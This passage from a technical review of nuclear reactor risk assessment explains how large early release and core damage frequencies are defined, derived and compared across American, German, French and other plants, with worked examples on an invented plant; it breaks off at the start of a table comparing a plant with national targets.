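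A time limit also needs a rule for releases that last for hours. Suppose the bypass release begins at 8 hours and continues at a steady rate for 10 hours. By hour 10, only 1,000 TBq has escaped, or 0.4 percent of the cesium. The second figure is 4 × 10⁻⁷ if the analyst counts the whole of any release that begins within 10 hours, and 1 × 10⁻⁷ if the analyst counts only what has escaped by hour 10. The survey's summary of the Czech definition, more than 1 percent "up to 10 h from fuel damage", could mean either rule.

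Whether this plant has an early release under the Finnish definition depends on when core damage occurs, because the definition counts time from the initiating event and the release times are counted from core damage. If core damage occurs 1 hour after the initiating event, the containment failure 3 hours later happens at hour 4 and counts as early. If core damage takes 3 hours, the same failure happens at hour 6, and no release in the table is early.

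### Roads, plans and earthquakes

The American figure for the invented plant changes with the time people need to get away, even if nothing at the plant changes.

| People have left by | Releases that come first | LERF, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours after core damage | None | 0 |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 9 hours | 3 and 8 hours | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The calculated LERF would be four times as high if evacuation took nine hours instead of six, whether because a bridge had closed, traffic from a new suburb had filled the only main road, or officials were slower to give the order. LERF in the American sense therefore depends on the plant's surroundings and emergency plan as well as on the plant itself. By tying LERF to evacuation, the 1997 definition brought back the dependence on the site that the commissioners had tried to remove in 1990.

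Earthquakes strengthen this dependence. A severe earthquake can disable several safety systems at once, and can also block roads, bring down bridges, silence sirens and occupy the emergency services. Evacuation is therefore likely to be slowest in some of the accidents in which the plant has lost the most equipment.

Suppose earthquakes cause a third of the bypass accidents at the invented plant, or 1 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and evacuation after a severe earthquake takes 12 hours. The releases from these accidents, at 8 hours, would reach people who have not yet left, so the plant's LERF would be 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year. An analyst who assumed a six-hour evacuation in every sequence would report half of that. The frequencies of releases above 100 TBq, and of releases above 1 percent within 10 hours, would be the same under either assumption.

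If the roads stayed closed for two days, even the release at 40 hours would reach people near the plant. It would probably still be too small to count as a large early release, because it contains about a sixth as much cesium as the 12-hour release that Hanson and colleagues matched to one early death.

A fixed time limit is easier to apply and makes figures from different sites easier to compare, since two analysts with the same release times will get the same answer. But ten hours may be ample time to evacuate open countryside and too little after an earthquake. A fixed limit would count both cases the same way, although the danger to people is very different.

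### Where the benchmark of 1 in 100,000 comes from

American regulators compare a plant's LERF with a benchmark of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, which comes from the two health objectives in the NRC's 1986 policy. The first is that the average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The second sets the same proportion for deaths from cancer.

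The NRC put the ordinary risk of accidental death at 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year and derived from it the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for people within a mile of the plant boundary. It put the ordinary risk of dying from cancer at 2 × 10⁻³ per year, which gives an objective of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for people within ten miles.

White sets out how the NRC staff got from the first objective to a limit on LERF, following Appendix D of NUREG-1860, an NRC study of rules for future plants. The risk to the average person is a sum over all the releases that could kill quickly:

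risk of early death = sum of (frequency of each release × chance of early death if it happens)

The staff simplified this by assuming that a single release accounts for all the risk. They chose a severe one, in which the containment fails early and the release comes before people can evacuate. In the Level 3 PRA for Surry, the average person nearby had about a 3 percent chance of early death after such a release. The highest frequency that meets the objective is then

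LERF = (5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 0.03 = 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The staff rounded this down to 1 × 10⁻⁵. At that frequency, the risk of early death is 1 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.03, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is 60 percent of the objective.

The staff derived the benchmark for CDF, 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, in a similar way. They assumed that core damage always leads to a large release through a failed containment, and used the highest chance of a fatal cancer in the Surry study, 0.004. Dividing 2 × 10⁻⁶ by 0.004 gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, which they also rounded down. The rounding leaves a margin of a factor of five for CDF but only 1.7 for LERF.

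### What the margin hides

The rounding is only part of the margin, because the 3 percent chance is itself pessimistic for Surry. White lists the releases that contributed most to the risk of early death there. The labels come from the original study, and those ending in 3 mark early releases.

| Release | Chance of early death | Frequency, per year | Share of early-death risk |
|---|---|---|---|
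| SUR-07-2 | 0.034 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 24% |
| SUR-03-3 | 0.0044 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 20% |
| SUR-11-3 | 0.022 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 17% |
| SUR-05-3 | 0.016 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10% |
| SUR-10-3 | 0.029 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8% |
| SUR-07-3 | 0.009 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8% |
| SUR-06-3 | 0.013 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 6% |
| All others | | | 7% |

The staff's figure of 0.03 is the chance of death for SUR-10-3, which contributes only 8 percent of the risk. The frequency-weighted average across the seven listed releases is about 0.011. Using that average instead would give a limit of about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, more than four times the benchmark. Surry's total risk of early death in this table is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or 3 percent of the objective. White calls the derivation extremely conservative, which is fair for Surry.

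The margin depends on which releases analysts count, however. The seven releases add up to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and SUR-03-3 makes up more than half of that but has a low chance of killing anyone. An analyst whose size threshold excluded it would report 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per year, although the risk to people near the plant would be the same. The average chance of death among the remaining releases would rise to about 0.02, which would reduce the margin.

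The definition of "early" has a similar effect. The largest contributor, SUR-07-2, has the highest chance of early death in the table but is not in the early group. An analyst who counted only that group would leave out about a quarter of the risk that LERF is supposed to represent.

The calculation is also based on one plant. At a LERF of 1 × 10⁻⁵, a plant meets the objective only if the average chance of early death is 0.05 or less. A larger reactor or a slower evacuation could raise the chance above 0.05. With Surry's chance of 0.03, a person living beside two reactors, each at the benchmark, would face a risk of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year, above the objective. White expects calculations using each plant's own data to give different limits.

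The ordinary risk of accidental death has also changed. The figure of 5 × 10⁻⁴ dates from the 1970s, when road accidents made up about half of it. By 2022 the American rate was 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, largely because of drug overdoses. White doubts that overdoses should count as an accident that people are generally exposed to. Including them would raise the calculated limit to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, which would still round down to 1 × 10⁻⁵, so the benchmark is best read as an order of magnitude.

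### What a large release frequency adds

At the invented plant, the containment failure at 40 hours makes up two thirds of LRF but does not count toward LERF. Almost everyone nearby would have left by then, so the release would probably cause no early deaths. It would still spread 1,250 TBq of cesium-137, more than 12 times the Japanese threshold. The NRC glossary has a separate term, large late release frequency, for accidents of this kind.

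At Fukushima, the clearest real case, nobody died of acute radiation exposure, but the authorities kept whole towns empty for years. A metric used as a proxy for early deaths would have given little indication of that outcome.

An NRC memo on spent fuel pools shows how widely the numbers of early deaths and cancer deaths from an accident can differ. Staff estimated the consequences of a severe pool accident one year after a plant's final shutdown, assuming early evacuation and the population density around Surry. They expected between 0.005 and 0.5 early deaths, but between 2,000 and 7,000 cancer deaths within 100 miles. These estimates do not apply to core damage, because the accident involves old fuel outside the reactor. Even so, the NRC's draft *Pool Performance Guideline* applied the agency's approach to CDF and LERF to these pools.

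The United States has no numerical goal for land contamination. According to the NRC history, the staff noted in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown contamination to be a major harm to society, and that none of the agency's goals covered it. In 2000 they considered adding a goal but advised against it because their predictions of contamination far from a plant were not good enough. They proposed adding a sentence to the policy that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. In 2001 the commissioners decided not to issue a revised policy.

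After Fukushima the staff offered the commissioners three options: leave the rules alone, update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis, or explore larger changes such as a policy on property damage outside the plant. The advisory committee favored exploring the larger changes, although three members preferred updating the guidance. In March 2013 the commissioners chose to update the guidance. They added that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of public health.

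The argument for LERF is that it follows from a health objective, through the calculation above, and concentrates on the accidents that leave people no time to escape. The NRC's guideline for LRF has no such link and is far stricter than the early-death objective. A plant owner trying to meet this guideline might spend money on preventing slow releases that people could avoid, and neglect a faster, more dangerous one.

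LRF covers the harm that remains after a successful evacuation. If the size threshold is fixed, calculating LRF also requires no assumptions about roads, sirens or the decisions of local officials. It better indicates whether the containment will hold for days, which is partly why the NRC first used it for new designs.

LRF still depends on time, though less visibly. If the analysts at the invented plant stopped their simulations 24 hours after core damage, they would miss the containment failure at 40 hours, and the calculated LRF would drop from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁷. Crews would also have 40 hours to restore cooling or bring in pumps, and an analyst who gave them no credit for this would overstate the frequency. Late releases are harder to model than early ones because people have longer to intervene.

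The two metrics measure different harms, and it is better to publish both. South Korea already has targets for both. A country that keeps only LERF needs another way to account for contaminated land. The United States mainly uses cost-benefit analysis for this.

### The switch for new American reactors

For about 15 years the NRC used both metrics for different reactors. The large release guideline of 1986 had no time limit, and the agency kept applying it to new designs even after it gave up trying to define "large". Designers also had to show that the containment would fail in less than 10% of core damage accidents, a measure called the conditional containment failure probability. For advanced designs, the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents, and should still prevent an uncontrolled release after that.

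In 1997, when owners were beginning to use their PRAs to request changes, the staff proposed using LERF and CDF for operating plants. Owners whose LERF was above 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year would be expected to propose only changes that did not raise it. The staff said that closer management attention to plants between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per year would preserve the intent of the older guideline.

This left a problem for new plants about to start operating, because their designers had calculated LRF, but the guidance for changing a plant's license and the inspection program both relied on LERF. NRC staff addressed the mismatch in *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors* (2012), a policy paper also known as SECY-12-0081. They reported that the design documents all defined LRF somewhat differently because the NRC had never approved a definition. Reviewers could still work with these definitions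 because they were conservative. General Electric, for example, used a dose limit for its advanced boiling-water reactor instead of defining a large release, and the limit was so low that any truly large release would exceed it.

The staff offered the commissioners three choices:

- Keep LRF and the containment failure probability throughout a new plant's life. The figures would stay consistent with the design documents, but LRF would still have no common definition, and the existing guidance would be hard to apply.
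- Keep both and add LERF. The NRC could then go on tracking long-term containment performance, but owners would have more work and two similar metrics to explain.
- Switch to LERF by the time the owner first loads fuel, and stop using the other two. All operating reactors would then have the same metrics, but the NRC would lose its measure of how a change at the plant affects late containment failure.

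They recommended the switch and, to make up for part of the loss, planned to add the 24-hour containment goal to the discussion in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The advisory committee agreed in a letter to the NRC, and the commissioners approved the switch on October 22, 2012, in the *Staff Requirements* (2012) memorandum.

The commissioners also asked for a paper on the history of LRF, with the arguments for and against requiring it at all operating reactors, possibly alongside LERF. The NRC staff delivered it on March 22, 2013, as SECY-13-0029. The United States did not add LRF for operating plants. LERF is the only U.S. Level 2 metric in the 2026 survey by Gordon and colleagues.

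If the invented plant were a new American design, then before loading fuel its owner would report an LRF of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is 20 percent above the guideline of 1 × 10⁻⁶. After loading fuel, the owner would report a LERF of 1 × 10⁻⁷, which is 1 percent of the benchmark of 1 × 10⁻⁵. The reported frequency would fall 12-fold and the value it is compared with would rise tenfold, with no change to the reactor.

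The containment failure probability also depends on what counts as a failure. If analysts count only the two containment failures and the bypass, it is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.06, which meets the limit of 0.1. If they also count deliberate venting through the filter, it is 0.15, which exceeds the limit.

The NRC's formal policy does not reflect these changes. In 2000 the commissioners agreed in principle to replace the large release guideline with LERF and CDF, but a year later they declined to issue the revised policy, so the 1986 text, which does not define "large release", is still in force. In August 2026 the agency published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), on acceptable ways for applicants to develop metrics for the whole plant and the objectives that go with them. It took comments until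 September 21.

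## Why reported frequencies differ between plants and countries

Differing definitions of core damage and large early release explain only part of the variation in reported frequencies. American plant owners use a shared standard, but their estimates still differ widely. Some of the variation reflects real differences in equipment and location. The rest comes from analysts' choices about which accidents to include, how much help to expect from operators, and which failure records to trust.

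### The spread among American plants

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis*, an appendix to the agency's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, gives medians and means for the estimates that Siu and colleagues collected.

| Measure | Reactors | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDF, per year | 61 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LERF, per year | 55 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

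The highest CDF is twice the median, while the lowest is less than a tenth of it. A low figure can mean that the plant is well protected or that the study left out some accidents, and the two accounts of these data disagree about how often studies did so. Siu and colleagues say all 61 estimates cover internal events, such as pipe breaks and equipment faults, as well as fires, floods and external hazards such as earthquakes. The NRC says a minority cover only internal events, and adds that analysts sometimes treat external events much less rigorously than internal ones.

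Reactor type does not explain the spread either. Siu and colleagues found a 20-fold range of CDFs among boiling-water reactors alone, from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵.

Each estimate also has its own uncertainty. *Perspectives on Frequency of Core Damage* reports the results of the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, which gave a range for each CDF. For internal events, the 95th percentile was 10 to 100 times the 5th percentile, and the ranges overlapped. The NRC had relatively high confidence that Grand Gulf, a boiling-water reactor in Mississippi, had a lower CDF than Surry or Sequoyah. It did not consider the difference between Surry and Sequoyah very significant.

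A calculation shows what ranges this wide do to a ranking. Suppose two plants have median CDFs of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, and that each has a 30-fold range between its 5th and 95th percentiles. If both uncertainties are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and independent of each other, the probability that the first plant really has the lower CDF is

P = Φ(ln 3 ÷ (*σ* × √2)), with *σ* = ln 30 ÷ 3.29 = 1.03

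where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.77, so there is almost a one in four chance that the ranking is wrong. If both studies took their failure rates from the same source, some of the errors would cancel and the ranking would be more reliable.

The NRC also advised caution about any CDF below 1 × 10⁻⁵, because the accidents that analysts leave out matter more when the total is small. If the missing accidents have a combined frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁶, including them would raise a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ by 6 percent but quadruple a CDF of 1 × 10⁻⁶. Grand Gulf's median CDF was about 1 × 10⁻⁶, but its 95th percentile was above 1 × 10⁻⁵. Siu and colleagues give a range of 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ for new reactor designs, all below the NRC's 1 × 10⁻⁵ threshold.

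### Real differences in equipment and site

The two boiling-water reactors in the NRC's 1990 study, Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf, had much lower CDFs from internal events than the three pressurized-water reactors. The NRC attributed much of the difference to equipment. A typical boiling-water reactor has two high-pressure and two low-pressure systems that can put water directly into the vessel, and several improvised alternatives such as the fire pumps. A pressurized-water reactor generally has one high-pressure and one low-pressure system, plus tanks of pressurized water. Pipe breaks, often a leading cause of core damage in the pressurized-water reactors, therefore contributed little in the boiling-water reactors.

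Electric power mattered even more. Peach Bottom has four diesel generators that its two reactors can share, and its maintenance program had cut the diesels' failure rate to about a tenth of what it was. Grand Gulf has three sources of emergency power for one reactor, one of which is a different type and independent of the other two. These advantages don't come from the reactor type, and the NRC warned that a boiling-water reactor with poor emergency power could have more core damage from power losses than a pressurized-water reactor with good emergency power.

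Some of the gap may come from the proxy for core damage, since the 1990 study used a much lower water level for boiling-water reactors.

A plant's location affects its reported frequencies mainly through external hazards, where it is hard to tell a real difference between sites from a disagreement among experts. For Surry and Peach Bottom, the NRC calculated the CDF from earthquakes twice, once with hazard estimates from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and once with estimates from EPRI, and reported the results separately.

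### The same plant studied twice

Repeated studies of one plant give better evidence than comparisons between plants, because the site and the basic design stay the same. The NRC's 1975 and 1990 studies both covered Surry and Peach Bottom. The median CDF from internal events was lower in the 1990 study for both plants, more clearly for Peach Bottom, but the ranges from the two studies overlapped considerably.

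Between two studies of Surry, changes to the plant lowered the CDF and changes to the analysis raised it. The owner had connected the emergency pumps, backup feedwater and water tanks of the plant's two reactors, so that either could draw on the other's. Analysts had also learned that the seals of the main coolant pumps can leak when they lose cooling, and including these leaks raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. The CDF fell overall, but comparing only the two totals would underestimate how much the connections had helped.

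At Peach Bottom, changes to the plant and changes in the analysis both lowered the reported frequency. The plant had improved its defenses against accidents in which the control rods fail to stop the reactor, and better simulations of those accidents predicted lower power and therefore more time for operators to act. The 1990 analysts also gave credit for venting the containment and for some chance that cooling would continue after the containment failed. The 1975 analysts had given no credit for recovery except the return of electric power.

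The most detailed comparison comes from Germany. The Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a technical safety organization, studied Biblis B, a large pressurized-water reactor, in two phases. It published Phase A in 1979 and Phase B a decade later. *German Risk Study Nuclear Power Plants Phase B* (1990) contains enough detail to follow the change between the phases step by step.

| Step | Change, per year | Running total, per year |
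|---|---|---|
| Phase A result, internal events | | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Same events, analyzed again in Phase B | −6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Internal events added in Phase B | +0.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fire, flood, earthquake and aircraft crash | up to +0.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Credit for emergency measures | −2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last figure is about a twentieth of the first, but Biblis B did not become 20 times safer in ten years. The fivefold reduction in the second row reflects changes to both the plant and the method. The owner had automated the controlled cooldown after a small leak, which operators previously had to do by hand, and had added ways to reconnect the plant to the grid if the diesels failed. GRS attributed the improvement mainly to these plant changes, but it had also replaced pessimistic success criteria with realistic ones and did not publish separate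 figures for the effects of the plant changes and the new criteria.

*German Risk Study*, by GRS analysts Hoertner and von Linden, gives only the direction of each effect. Realistic criteria and plant changes lowered the core melt frequency, while the plant's own failure records and the additional initiating events raised it.

Comparisons between countries face the same difficulty. EPRI published an English translation of Phase A and judged that its differences from the American study of 1975 were not statistically significant. Its foreword called such comparisons not "particularly fruitful" and said the benefit of a risk study is finding the accidents that dominate the risk. That advice helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it does not help a reader who has only the two totals.

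### Which accidents the study includes

Setting the scope of a PRA involves separate choices about which sources of radioactivity, reactor operating states and hazards that can start an accident to include, and how many of the three levels to cover.

At Biblis B, fires, floods, earthquakes and aircraft crashes made up about 12 percent of the total frequency before emergency measures. Earthquakes accounted for most of that, about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The share can be larger elsewhere, and readers cannot tell how large it is from a study that leaves out these hazards.

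Even studies by a single operator can differ. *Complementary safety assessments*, by the French nuclear regulator ASNR, lists what the PRAs for France's standard reactor series covered in 2011.

| Reactor series | Covered in Level 1 | Covered in Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 megawatts | Internal failures, fire | Internal failures |
| 1,300 megawatts | Internal failures | Internal failures |
| 1,400 megawatts | Internal failures | No study yet |

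Analysts planned to add fire, flooding and the spent fuel pool building to the 1,300-megawatt studies at the next ten-year review. Until then, a reader comparing the CDFs of the 900- and 1,300-megawatt series would have had to remove fire from the 900-megawatt figure so that both had the same scope.

Newer studies cover more, but not always everything. EDF Energy reports a CDF of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for the British version of the EPR, a recent French design. The figure includes all operating states and internal and external hazards except earthquakes. At Biblis B, earthquakes alone contributed four times this figure. The EPR's earthquake risk may be far lower because it is a newer design on a different site, but readers cannot confirm that from the published total.

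National targets also differ in what they cover. In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, the French objective for new plants is 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year for internal events, with power operation and shutdown treated separately, but the limit is 1 × 10⁻⁵ when hazards and all types of failure are included. India's limit is 1 × 10⁻⁶ both for internal events alone and for internal events and external hazards together. The Netherlands also uses 1 × 10⁻⁶, with no scope given. A plant could therefore meet one country's 1 × 10⁻⁶ target and miss another's.

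European regulators have tried to narrow the differences. According to ASNR, the reference levels of WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, call for Level 1 and Level 2 studies of every type of operating reactor. The studies should cover all relevant internal and external causes of accidents in the reactor or the spent fuel pool. They have to include external hazards only as far as the state of the art allows, and analysts may otherwise use other methods. Two studies can therefore both follow the reference levels even if only one includes a frequency for earthquakes.

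### Accidents during shutdown

A study limited to full power leaves out accidents that start during shutdown. A reactor produces much less heat then, but crews take pumps and generators out of service for maintenance, and some automatic protections are off.

How much shutdown accidents add to a plant's core damage frequency (CDF) depends on how likely core damage is per hour during shutdown compared with at power. For a reactor that runs 90 percent of the year and has a CDF of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per calendar year from accidents at power, including shutdown adds 11 percent if core damage is equally likely per hour in both states, and 56 percent if it is five times as likely during shutdown.

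*A probabilistic safety assessment of the standard French 900MWe pressurized water reactor* (1990) reported that French analysts had completed Level 1 studies of the country's 900- and 1,300-megawatt reactors. *Probabilistic safety assessment of the French PWR 900 Mwe series* (Corenwinder, Bertrand and colleagues, 2002) updated the 900-megawatt study with plant changes and new data, and as a result reassessed many accident sequences and identified new ones. One of the significant accidents it highlighted was cold overpressurization, in which the pressure rises too high while the reactor vessel is cold and its steel is more brittle. This can happen while a reactor is shut down or starting up, so a study of full-power operation would not find it.

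GRS studied floods in the space around the containment at Biblis B, both at power and during shutdown. It estimated that such floods would begin four times as often during shutdown as at power. It estimated the frequency of the uncontrolled accidents that follow at 1 × 10⁻⁷ per year at power and no more than 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year during shutdown.

### Spent fuel pools

Used fuel stays under water in a pool for years after it leaves the reactor, and it can overheat if the pool drains or loses cooling. CDF does not include this. The Czech rules for judging plant changes use fuel damage frequency (FDF) instead:

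FDF = CDF + frequency of fuel damage in the pool

According to Gordon and colleagues, the Czech rules do not allow a change if the overall fuel damage frequency (FDF) is above 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year. A plant with a CDF of 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year and a fuel damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year in the spent fuel pool would be below the threshold if analysts counted only the reactor, but above it, at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, if they added the pool.

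Switzerland sets the same objective of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for existing plants for CDF in its law and for FDF in its regulator's rules. The FDF objective is stricter because FDF includes more accidents.

Most figures also describe one reactor at a time, so they do not give the risk of a site with several.

### Credit for emergency measures

Emergency measures accounted for the largest single change in frequency in the second German study. The figure of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year is the frequency of accidents that the safety systems fail to control, but in many of these the core has not yet melted. In the most frequent one, the plant loses its normal feedwater and its main way of removing heat, and operators have about 80 minutes to prevent a meltdown. They can open valves to lower the pressure and then pump in water by whatever means still work.

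GRS assumed that such measures would succeed 99 percent of the time, but less often in several accidents where time or conditions were less favorable. This reduced the core melt frequency to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. With 99 percent success in every accident, the frequency would have been about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year, so the less favorable accidents account for nearly all of the remaining frequency.

The assumption rests on limited evidence, since GRS did not yet have detailed documents on the measures and called its assessment preliminary. The frequency is also proportional to the share of accidents that operators fail to stop, which was about 14 percent. If they failed twice as often, the frequency would be about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

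Either German figure could appear as the plant's result, but neither is exactly an American CDF. The CDFs in the NRC's studies of Surry and Byron already include credit for preventing core damage by pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves. Comparing an American CDF with the German figure of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ would therefore make Biblis B look worse than it was. The German figure of 4 × 10⁻⁶ is closer in this respect, although it counts core melt rather than core damage.

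The same question applies to the portable pumps and generators that plants bought after Fukushima. The Duane Arnold simulations showed that the equipment works if operators use it, but a PRA must also include the probability that they move it into place and connect it in time.

In the invented reactor from the first section, the loss of grid power contributes 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ of a total CDF of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the plant has a portable pump and crews fail to connect it in time in 30 percent of these accidents, that contribution falls to 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the total to 8 × 10⁻⁶. An owner who bought the pump but left it out of the PRA would still report 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. After a severe earthquake, damaged roads and buildings could push the failure rate far above 30 percent.

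### Conservative and realistic success criteria

Analysts can take a success criterion from the plant's licensing analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, or from realistic simulations, which often show that less equipment would be enough.

Phase A of the German study took the first approach. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The German Risk Study*, analysts treated a system as having failed completely if fewer of its parts worked than the licensing analysis had assumed, although there were good reasons to believe a weakened system would still protect the core. Phase B replaced these criteria with simulations. Hoertner and von Linden report that if the plant began cooling down at 100 °C per hour within 30 minutes, one of the four high-pressure pumps and one of the four low-pressure pumps would be enough for a pipe leak of any size. The tanks of pressurized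 water, meant for rapid refilling after larger breaks, were not needed to prevent core damage.

In the introduction to its compendium, the NRC says that criteria were inconsistent at similar American plants because some owners relied on conservative design analyses and others on more realistic ones.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each of two relief valves fails to open once in 100 attempts, and a shared cause disables both once in 2,000 attempts.

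| Success criterion | Chance that the valves fail to meet it | Chance of failure including operator error |
|---|---|---|
| Both valves must open | 0.0204 | 0.040 |
| One valve must open | 0.0006 | 0.021 |

If only valve failures are counted, the stricter criterion makes failure 34 times as likely. If operators also fail to start the procedure in 2 percent of cases, the ratio drops to about two, because that error adds the same probability under both criteria. A change in success criteria therefore matters most where equipment failures dominate the sequence.

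### Failure records and human error

Analysts can estimate how often a pump fails using data from the plant itself, other plants or other industries. The plant's own data are the most relevant, but they may include only a few failures.

Hoertner and von Linden tried to combine these sources for about 50 kinds of component failure at Biblis B. They started with the Phase A estimates, which came mostly from outside the nuclear industry. They updated these with records from up to eight Swedish plants, one American plant and two German reactors, and then with records from Biblis B itself.

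In about half of these, the plant's own records did not match the general records well. In more than three quarters of those cases, using the general records lowered the estimate. For example, pumps that remove decay heat failed to start at Biblis B clearly more often than the other data suggested.

Reported failure rates may differ because one plant is worse, but Hoertner and von Linden raised other possible explanations. Some foreign records might be incomplete, might not count a failed circuit breaker as a pump failure, or might cover only failures during power operation. Someone might also have wrongly converted failures per attempt into failures per hour. Hoertner and von Linden decided to use only the records from Biblis B.

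The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a pump has failed 4 times in 20,000 hours. A standard method that uses no outside information adds half a failure to the count:

failure rate = (4 + 0.5) ÷ 20,000 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

If an analyst gives the general records the same weight as 2 failures in 100,000 hours, the result is

failure rate = (4 + 2) ÷ (20,000 + 100,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

The first rate is 4.5 times the second. If an accident requires two such pumps to fail independently, its frequency differs about 20-fold.

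Better records can also lower a result. Siu and colleagues note that early PRAs used expert judgment to estimate initiating event frequencies, and that those estimates were higher than later statistical ones.

The probability of failures with a shared cause is harder to estimate. In most of the modelled accidents that began with a disturbance during normal operation at Biblis B, the steam generators lost their water supply. One of the four emergency feedwater pumps is enough to remove the heat, so independent pump failures contribute little to the result. The result depends mostly on the chance that one cause disables all four pumps, and GRS had very few cases from which to estimate that chance.

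Estimates of human error rely even more on judgment. Hoertner and von Linden had little operating experience to draw on, so they relied mainly on a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. At Biblis B, the most important human errors were failures to connect a backup water supply from the neighboring reactor after the emergency feedwater pumps had failed. If one analyst put the chance of that error at 1 in 100 and another put it at 1 in 10, their frequencies for those accident sequences would differ tenfold, even if they agreed about all the equipment.

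### Cut-offs and averages

A PRA contains so many combinations of failures that computer programs discard those below a chosen cut-off frequency. The discarded combinations may add up to a significant frequency even though each is negligible. If 10,000 combinations each have a frequency of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per year, a cut-off of 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year removes 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year from the total. That is 1 percent of a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, but half of a CDF of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

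GRS did not examine one group of accidents at Biblis B because its combined frequency was below 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year. Leaving it out is reasonable for a plant whose final result is 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, but the same cut-off would exceed the entire CDF of the safest new designs in the American figures.

Published totals also differ in the kind of average they use. The 1975 American study gave medians, while the 1990 study gave both medians and means. The owners' figures that Siu and colleagues collected are point estimates, which analysts usually calculate using a single value for each failure rate.

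A point estimate can fall below the true mean even if every input is itself a mean. Suppose two identical pumps share a failure probability *p* that analysts know only roughly. The chance that both fail independently is *p*², and its mean is

mean of *p*² = (mean of *p*)² + variance of *p*

When two identical parts must both fail, each with probability *p*, a point estimate squares the mean of *p* and leaves out the variance. If *p* has a lognormal distribution, the usual choice in PRA, the true mean of *p*² is e^(*σ*²) times the point estimate, where *σ* is the standard deviation of ln *p*. This factor is 1.6 if the 95th percentile of *p* is three times its median, and 7 if it is ten times the median. The effect on the total CDF is smaller because many sequences do not depend on a pair of identical parts.

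### The NRC's own models

The NRC maintains its own PRA model, known as a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model, for every American plant. Because one organization makes the modeling choices, using these models might avoid some of the differences between owners' studies, but the NRC cautions that they may need extending to cover other hazards or plant conditions.

The SPAR models are also not fully independent of the owners' PRAs. According to the NRC, most of their success criteria came from those PRAs, including the inconsistencies between similar plants. If a SPAR result matches an owner's, the match may partly reflect the shared criteria. The NRC tried to check these criteria with its MELCOR studies.

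### Causes and sizes

The table lists the effects whose sizes have been measured or calculated. The sizes from Biblis B apply to that plant and can be quite different elsewhere.

| Cause | Difference in plant or study | Effect on the frequency | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better diesel maintenance, Peach Bottom | Plant | Lowers | Diesel failure rate cut about tenfold |
| Plant changes and realistic success criteria, Biblis B | Both | Lowers | Fivefold, for the same initiating events |
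| Leaks from pump seals, Surry | Study | Raises | Small-leak frequency up tenfold |
| More initiating events, Biblis B | Study | Raises | About half, for internal events |
| Fire, flood, earthquake and aircraft crash, Biblis B | Study | Raises | Up to 14 percent above internal events alone |
| Floods during shutdown, Biblis B | Study | Raises | At most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year |
| Emergency measures, Biblis B | Both | Lowers | About sevenfold |
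| General instead of plant-specific failure records, Biblis B | Study | Usually lowers | Poor match for about half of some 50 kinds of failure |
| Point estimate instead of mean, two identical parts | Study | Lowers | 1.6- to 7-fold, calculated |
| Uncertain inputs, five American plants | Study | Either way | 10- to 100-fold between the 5th and 95th percentiles |

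## How to compare two reported frequencies

Readers of a PRA usually compare its result with a target, another plant's result, or an earlier result for the same plant. Each comparison needs different checks, and comparing two results for the same plant is usually the safest.

### A plant and a target

Plant A is an invented example that has operated for decades and has a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The table compares its CDF with some of the national targets for existing plants that Gordon and colleagues collected.

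| Country | Target for existing plants, per year | Who set it | Result for plant A |
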